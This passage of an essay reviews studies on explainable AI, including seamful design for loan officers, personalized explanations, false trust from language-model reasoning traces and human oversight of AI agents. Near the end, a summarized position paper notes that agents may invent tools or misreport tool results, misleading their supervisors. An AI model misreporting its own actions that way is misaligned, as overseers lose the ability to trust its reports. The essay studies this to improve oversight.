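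The prediction is reasonable in Ahmed's case, where the seam is specific and applies directly to the refusal. But an officer who reads on a card that the system uses outdated rules might start overruling sound refusals, or might assume that anything not on the card is fine. To find out, researchers would have to give officers a mix of applications, some affected by the outdated limit, and see whether the card helped them identify those.

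The participants were also likely to favour the method. The researchers gave priority to people who had supplied detailed examples of their work, which they took as a sign of motivation, and then asked them to assess the method they had just learned. Participants compared it favourably with other tools for responsible AI, but they did so from memory because the study had no comparison group. Most of them design or study AI systems for a living, so the study provides more evidence about the people who would write seams than about those who would read them.

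Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They ask readers to treat the findings as "formative rather than evaluative", note that the results depend on the lending scenario, and call for long-term studies of the process and its effect on users. Elsewhere in the paper they are less careful, writing that participants' comments "validated" the goal of supporting user agency. Ehsan and Riedl go further in their later summary, where they list better explainability and greater user agency among the findings. They also describe the participants as 43 "real-world AI users", though only five were loan officers, the users the card was designed for.

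## Where the views part and what later studies show

Liao and Ehsan's two arguments have practical consequences that their own studies did not test. If people's backgrounds shape how they read an explanation, designers who know their readers should be able to choose better explanations. If seams are worth showing, people who see them should make better decisions. Later studies offer evidence on both points, though much of it is indirect.

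### Designing for a reader's background

The 2024 robot study suggests that a designer should know which kind of reader to expect. The opposing view is that people differ in many ways, but few of those differences change what they get from an explanation, so a team that builds a version for each kind of reader will waste most of its effort.

Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, asked whether personalization was a "rabbit hole". They had 149 people play moderators at a social media company. A classifier had labelled comments as toxic or non-toxic, and LIME picked out the ten words that counted most towards each label. The researchers examined whether participants' age, gender, personality and experience with AI were related to their engagement with the system, trust in it and understanding of it. Actual understanding was related only to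 age and openness, a personality trait, and not to experience with AI.

This is a good reason not to build an explanation for every personality type. But all participants saw the same kind of explanation, so the study could not show whether those who did badly with LIME would have done better with another kind. The participants also came from a general online panel, whereas Ehsan and colleagues deliberately compared two very different groups.

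*Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) did vary the explanation. In this experiment, 410 HR managers in Germany looked at a dashboard that ranked job applicants, then at a version with one of three explanations added: the features that mattered most, what-if examples, or the general ranking criteria. They rated both versions and judged five statements about each, including one about whether the second-ranked applicant had more suitable skills.

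Ratings rose significantly only among managers with medium or high AI literacy. This is weaker support for designing by background than it seems, because the ratings of low-literacy managers also rose, by 0.2 to 0.3 points, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 for the others. The study had only 91 low-literacy managers, divided among three explanations, which may have been too few to detect a gain.

Managers' actual understanding mostly did not improve. Low-literacy managers who saw what-if examples did slightly worse, falling from 2.93 correct answers out of five to 2.36. High-literacy managers who saw the important features improved from 1.98 to 3.35, but other high-literacy managers had scored above 1.98 on the same starting dashboard, so part of the improvement probably reflects an unusually low starting score. The managers rated their own literacy, and those who rated it highly tended to understand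 the dashboards less well, so a designer who sorted users with this questionnaire might be sorting them by confidence.

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven XAI charts, with and without an explanation written by a language model. The explanations raised self-rated understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 on five-point scales. People who rarely used XAI tools gained the most on both. Yet people who used AI often in everyday life gained more trust than those who used it seldom. A designer could reasonably define "AI beginners" by either kind of experience, but would reach opposite conclusions about whether beginners gain more trust.

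These comparisons were exploratory, and the experience measures are doubtful. About 59% of participants said they used XAI tools at least weekly, which is hard to believe of an online sample that excluded people with doctorates. Frequent users also tended to give higher ratings overall, so their ratings had less room to rise. The study measured only perceptions, so it can't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

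Knowledge of the subject may matter more than knowledge of AI. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe describes an experiment on diagnosing skin disease. AI help made non-experts more accurate, mostly because they deferred to a good model. They deferred most when a language model explained the prediction, even when it was wrong. Primary care clinicians caught more of the AI's mistakes and did best with a prediction and no explanation. The comparison isn't clean, because non-experts judged whether moles were cancerous while clinicians had to list possible diagnoses, but it suggests that experts sometimes do better without an explanation.

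Other differences between readers are mostly clear without an experiment. A blind loan applicant can't use a heat map, however much they know about AI. Yet *The Medicalization Gap in Accessible Explainable AI* (2026), a CHI workshop paper, found in its main search that 76 papers used explainable AI to diagnose or study disabled people, while only one designed explanations for them. A separate search on agents and language models found ten papers, none of which designed explanations for disabled users. The counts depend on the search terms, and doctors may be the right audience for a diagnostic tool's explanations. But one paper in 77 is very little for disabled users, whose needs designers can often identify in advance.

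The practical dispute is whether matching explanations to users' backgrounds helps them. Researchers could test this by giving half of a system's users the explanation expected to suit people with their background, and the other half the explanation that works best on average. If the matched half caught no more of the system's errors, the objection to personalization would extend well beyond personality traits. If it caught more, designers would have a reason to ask who their users are, and would know which facts about them to collect.

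### Better decisions or a feeling of understanding

Ehsan and colleagues expect people who know a system's limits to rely on it more sensibly. A sceptic could reply that a list of limits may make people feel better informed without changing how they decide.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured both people's judgments and their feelings. They showed high school graduates eight science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. The problems were hard enough that most participants could not check the answers themselves. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. Each of the five conditions had 25 participants.

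| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

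Palod and colleagues call the fourth column false trust. Their introduction states that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increased it compared with no explanation, but their figures show that people who saw no explanation had the highest rate. Only the one-sided argument led people to accept more wrong answers than they did with no information to judge them by.

People shown arguments on both sides did best, accepting 46.9% of the wrong answers, compared with 54.2% for people given no explanation. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference is about seven judgments and could easily be due to chance. People shown the reasoning trace were just as accurate overall.

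The study gives better evidence that people can feel informed when they are not. Participants said 83% of the time that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written the argument afterwards. They found the actual trace helpful only 56.5% of the time. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they judged 66.7% correctly, because the unhelpful traces more often came with wrong answers.

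What helped also varied by question. On problems that participants said they could solve given time, a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against, raised accuracy from 47.4% to 64.0%. On problems they said they already knew, accuracy was 80.0% with no explanation and 61.5% with the two-sided explanation. These subgroups are small, but the results suggest that a person's knowledge of the specific case may predict whether an explanation helps better than their general background does.

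The experiment does not test seams. A language model wrote the argument against each answer on the spot, and that argument could itself be wrong. A seam, such as the bank's outdated loan limit, is a known fact about the system and can affect many recommendations in the same way.

Two other studies that Liao co-wrote, as summarized by Palod and colleagues, give mixed support to the idea of showing limits. In the first, from 2020, confidence scores helped people adjust their trust in an AI system but did not make their decisions more accurate. In the second, from 2025, explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies reduced their reliance on wrong ones. Visible contradictions may therefore help users more than further explanation.

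In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested disclosure more directly. Participants could do a task themselves, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, or hand it to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Some participants knew nothing about the systems' quality, some saw each system's accuracy, and some saw both its accuracy and a score for the quality of its data, which stood for how well the system would generalize. The data score resembles a seam because a system can look accurate and still fail on cases unlike its data.

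Showing accuracy alone helped people avoid poor systems, and the benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. It helped less when poor systems dominated the market. People who saw both scores also avoided the poor systems, but they handed over only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% compared with delegating everything. The researchers tried full disclosure only in the market with the most poor systems, so it's unclear how people would have used it elsewhere. Unlike the people in the study, Nadia, the loan officer, can't pick a better system. She has to decide when to overrule the one she has.

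A search found no trial that showed seams to working users and measured their decisions. An earlier prototype by Eslami and colleagues had a fairly similar aim and showed people how an algorithm affected the content they saw. *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications* (2020) cites this work as an example of seamful design. Such a prototype can make people aware of an algorithm without giving them a decision that can be judged right or wrong.

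A useful trial with loan officers would tell one group about the outdated limit and give another only a general warning that the system makes mistakes. If the first group overruled more of the refusals caused by the limit, but no more of the sound ones, that would be strong evidence for showing seams. If both groups did equally well, the benefit would come from being on guard, and the work of finding and writing seams would be hard to justify.

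### Choosing seams for language models and agents

A lending model is used for one task in one kind of organization, but people use chatbots for almost anything, so a chatbot's designers can't list every setting in which their assumptions might fail.

Ehsan and Riedl took up this problem in *Explainable AI Reloaded*. Their example is Nadeem, a high school student who asked in early 2023 whether he could use ChatGPT for homework. To test it, they asked for a summary of one of their own papers. ChatGPT invented the authors' names and added a third dimension, "cultural", to a framework that had two. Ehsan almost missed the second error, even though he had written the paper.

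They argue that opening the model would not have helped Nadeem. Companies keep most popular models behind interfaces that do not allow inspection, and knowing what activates a particular neuron would not help him decide whether to trust a summary. They judge an explanation by whether the user can act on it. One option is to break a question into smaller ones that the user can check more easily. Nadeem could ask who wrote the paper, check the answer against its first page and learn that the summary was unreliable.

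They also recommend showing users seams, but their examples are the Wi-Fi map and the model trained on North American data, not a language model. For Nadeem, a seam might be that he expects the chatbot to have looked the paper up, when it may only have produced plausible text about it. Knowing this, he could open the paper.

*PatchLens* looks for the seam inside the model. A chatbot's reply appears as a finished block of text, but the model runs again for every token (a word or piece of a word). PatchLens lets people without AI training examine this process in models whose weights are public. Normally, only the last of a model's many layers produces a visible prediction. A technique called logit lens translates the state of every layer into words, so a user can watch "Rome" appear as the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of".

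The user can then test which of these states matter by dragging one from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into the sentence about the Colosseum. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the model was using information in that state. This technique, called activation patching, shows that Ehsan and Riedl made too sweeping a claim about closed boxes, at least for models with public weights, but it doesn't show that opening the boxes helps someone like Nadeem.

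In a randomized comparison with 61 non-experts, PatchLens users answered an average of 7.44 of 13 questions about language models correctly, compared with 8.66 for users of Transformer Explainer, an established teaching tool. The difference could be due to chance. PatchLens users found the work less mentally demanding, and 21 of 32 wrote a prompt from scratch, compared with one of 29 in the other group. Despite their lower scores, they rated their own understanding about as highly as the other group did. Two of their weakest topics were the ones Nadeem most needs to understand: that a model can be confident and wrong, and that producing a fact is different from retrieving it.

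PatchLens was meant to teach people how a model works, so revealing the model's mechanism was the right choice. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs different information. On either view, the user's task should determine which seams to show, but that leaves open who judges what the task requires.

Agents make that judgment harder. The organizers of the 2026 CHI workshop argued that existing explanations, including their own human-centered ones, work poorly for systems that plan many steps, use tools with real consequences and coordinate with other systems. An agent at the bank might collect Ahmed's records, add up his loans, run the lending model and write to him. Each step could have its own seams, and Nadia might see only a request to approve the letter.

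Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that people who supervise agents already face more material than they can review. These supervisors stop paying attention to what they approve when they are asked for approval repeatedly. An agent may also invent a tool or misreport what a tool returned, so its account of its own steps can mislead. Passi worked on both of Liao and Ehsan's 2024 studies, and here he and his coauthors recommend seamful design as a way to slow people down at important moments. But they also argue that better transparency is not enough, because tired people can't make good use of it. They suggest grouping related actions for review, requiring a check before risky steps, and giving supervisors breaks. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence on agents comes from users' own reports, but the concern about volume applies directly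 to a card full of seams.

The risk of overload is a good reason to keep the list short, but it also gives vendors an excuse to leave off the worst item. Erlei and colleagues note that AI providers generally have an incentive to publicize favourable information and hide the rest or obscure it with complexity. They point to food labels, where makers of healthier products tend to disclose voluntarily and makers of worse ones often don't. They fixed the disclosure rules in their own experiment, so it doesn't show how vendors would behave. The HR study offers limited real-world evidence. Its researchers looked at how vendors advertised their AI dashboards and found that most displayed no notice that the results came from AI.

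Vendors need to be involved because they know things about training and testing that nobody else does, but they can't find every seam. Only the bank would know that its loan limit had changed, and only its officers would know that they were too busy to check refusals. Vendors could reasonably give buyers and independent auditors a list of every seam they know of, buyers could add what they know, and the people who do the work could help choose the few seams that appear on screen. Keeping the full list elsewhere would protect users from overload without letting the vendor alone decide what they don't see.

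An experiment could test how much this division matters. Vendors, buyers and users would each choose five seams from the same full list for an agent. Researchers would plant errors in the agent's work, a check that Mitchell and colleagues also recommend, and other people would supervise the agent using either one of these selections or the whole list. If supervisors caught as many errors with the vendors' selection as with the users', the conflict of interest would matter less in practice than it seems to in theory. If they caught the fewest with the whole list, the worry about overload would be justified.
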